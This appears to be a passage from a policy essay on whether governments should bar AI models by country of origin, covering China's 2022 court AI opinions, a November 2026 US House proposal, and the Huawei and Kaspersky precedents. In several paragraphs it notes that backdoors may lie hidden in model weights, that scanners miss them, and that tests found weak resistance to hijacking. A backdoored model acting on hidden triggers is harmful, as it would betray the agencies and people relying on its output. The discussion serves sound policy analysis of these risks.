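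China's main rule on AI in courts is a set of opinions that the Supreme People's Court issued in 2022. Under these opinions, AI may not replace a judge's decision, however far the technology develops, and judges may decline its help. In the same document, the court set a goal for every court to use AI by the end of 2025, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, which also reports that judgments in Hainan now take less than half the time they used to. A judge under pressure to work at that speed may find it hard to decline AI's help. The opinions apply only to courts, so they don't bind the justice bureau in Zhanjiang or the prosecutors in Jinghai.

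### Should a government bar models by origin?

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, proposed barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Their report's 12 recommendations, as described by Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, also include building American open-weight models and requiring a list of the AI components in a product.

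The chairmen's main comparison is with Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of network equipment. American carriers bought the equipment because it was cheap, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues that models could be harder to remove, because companies can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) says the investigation concerned companies' consumer platforms. The three companies it examined (Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor) don't make public decisions, such as who receives benefits, so the case provides little direct evidence about such decisions.

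A better reason to consider a model's origin is that tests can't rule out hidden behaviour. Semafor reported that Senator Tom Cotton made this argument in July 2026, when he urged a ban for agencies and their contractors because backdoors may be present and audits give only limited assurance. Backdoor scanners have large gaps. If an agency can't exclude a backdoor, it is reasonable to ask whether the developer's government could order one and what that government would gain. A Chinese model is a worrying choice on both counts for summarising asylum claims from Hong Kong, but much less so for sorting letters about potholes.

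Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites as a precedent the US Commerce Department's 2024 ban on antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. The department banned the software, regardless of how well it worked, because Russian law could compel the company to cooperate with Russian intelligence services. The comparison is imperfect because antivirus software receives constant updates from its maker, whereas the developer of a downloaded model can't change the copy on an agency's server. The remaining danger is anything harmful already in the weights when the agency downloaded them. The article favours testing before restriction and warns that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary.

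Origin can also be hard to define. The Jinghai prosecutors' model was very likely an American Llama that DeepSeek had retrained. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) describes a provision in the Senate's proposed defence budget law that would cover such cases by restricting models substantially derived from listed Chinese ones, including through training on their outputs. A separate bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would apply to the whole federal government, but neither had become law by mid-October 2026. A broad definition closes a loophole, but an agency could enforce it only if suppliers disclosed every model they had built on, and many suppliers may not know all of them.

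Critics prefer to test every model the same way. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* argues that safety rules good enough for American models should be good enough for foreign ones. Anthropic, which sells closed models and so competes with open-weight developers, opposes a blanket ban on open weights and wants mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models. Brookings warns that bans invite retaliation and says national security claims usually come with little evidence. That last point seems too strong, since government tests have repeatedly found political slant and weak resistance to hijacking in Chinese models. But testing revealed those problems, which is a reason to test American and European models just as thoroughly.

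A purchasing rule is also much narrower than a general ban. The Atlantic Council points out that the federal government can decline to buy particular AI products without stopping private companies from running public weights. This narrow scope makes the chairmen's proposal easier to defend but limits what it can achieve. The chairmen mention breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model, but a rule about federal contracts would not have stopped the attacker from using it.

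A public office would probably do best to treat a model's country of origin as one reason to demand more evidence, or to choose another model when the developer's government has a stake in the decisions. Origin can't replace the office's own tests. Officials who follow an American model without reading the file could still refuse the wrong people, and a ban on Chinese models would not help those people appeal.
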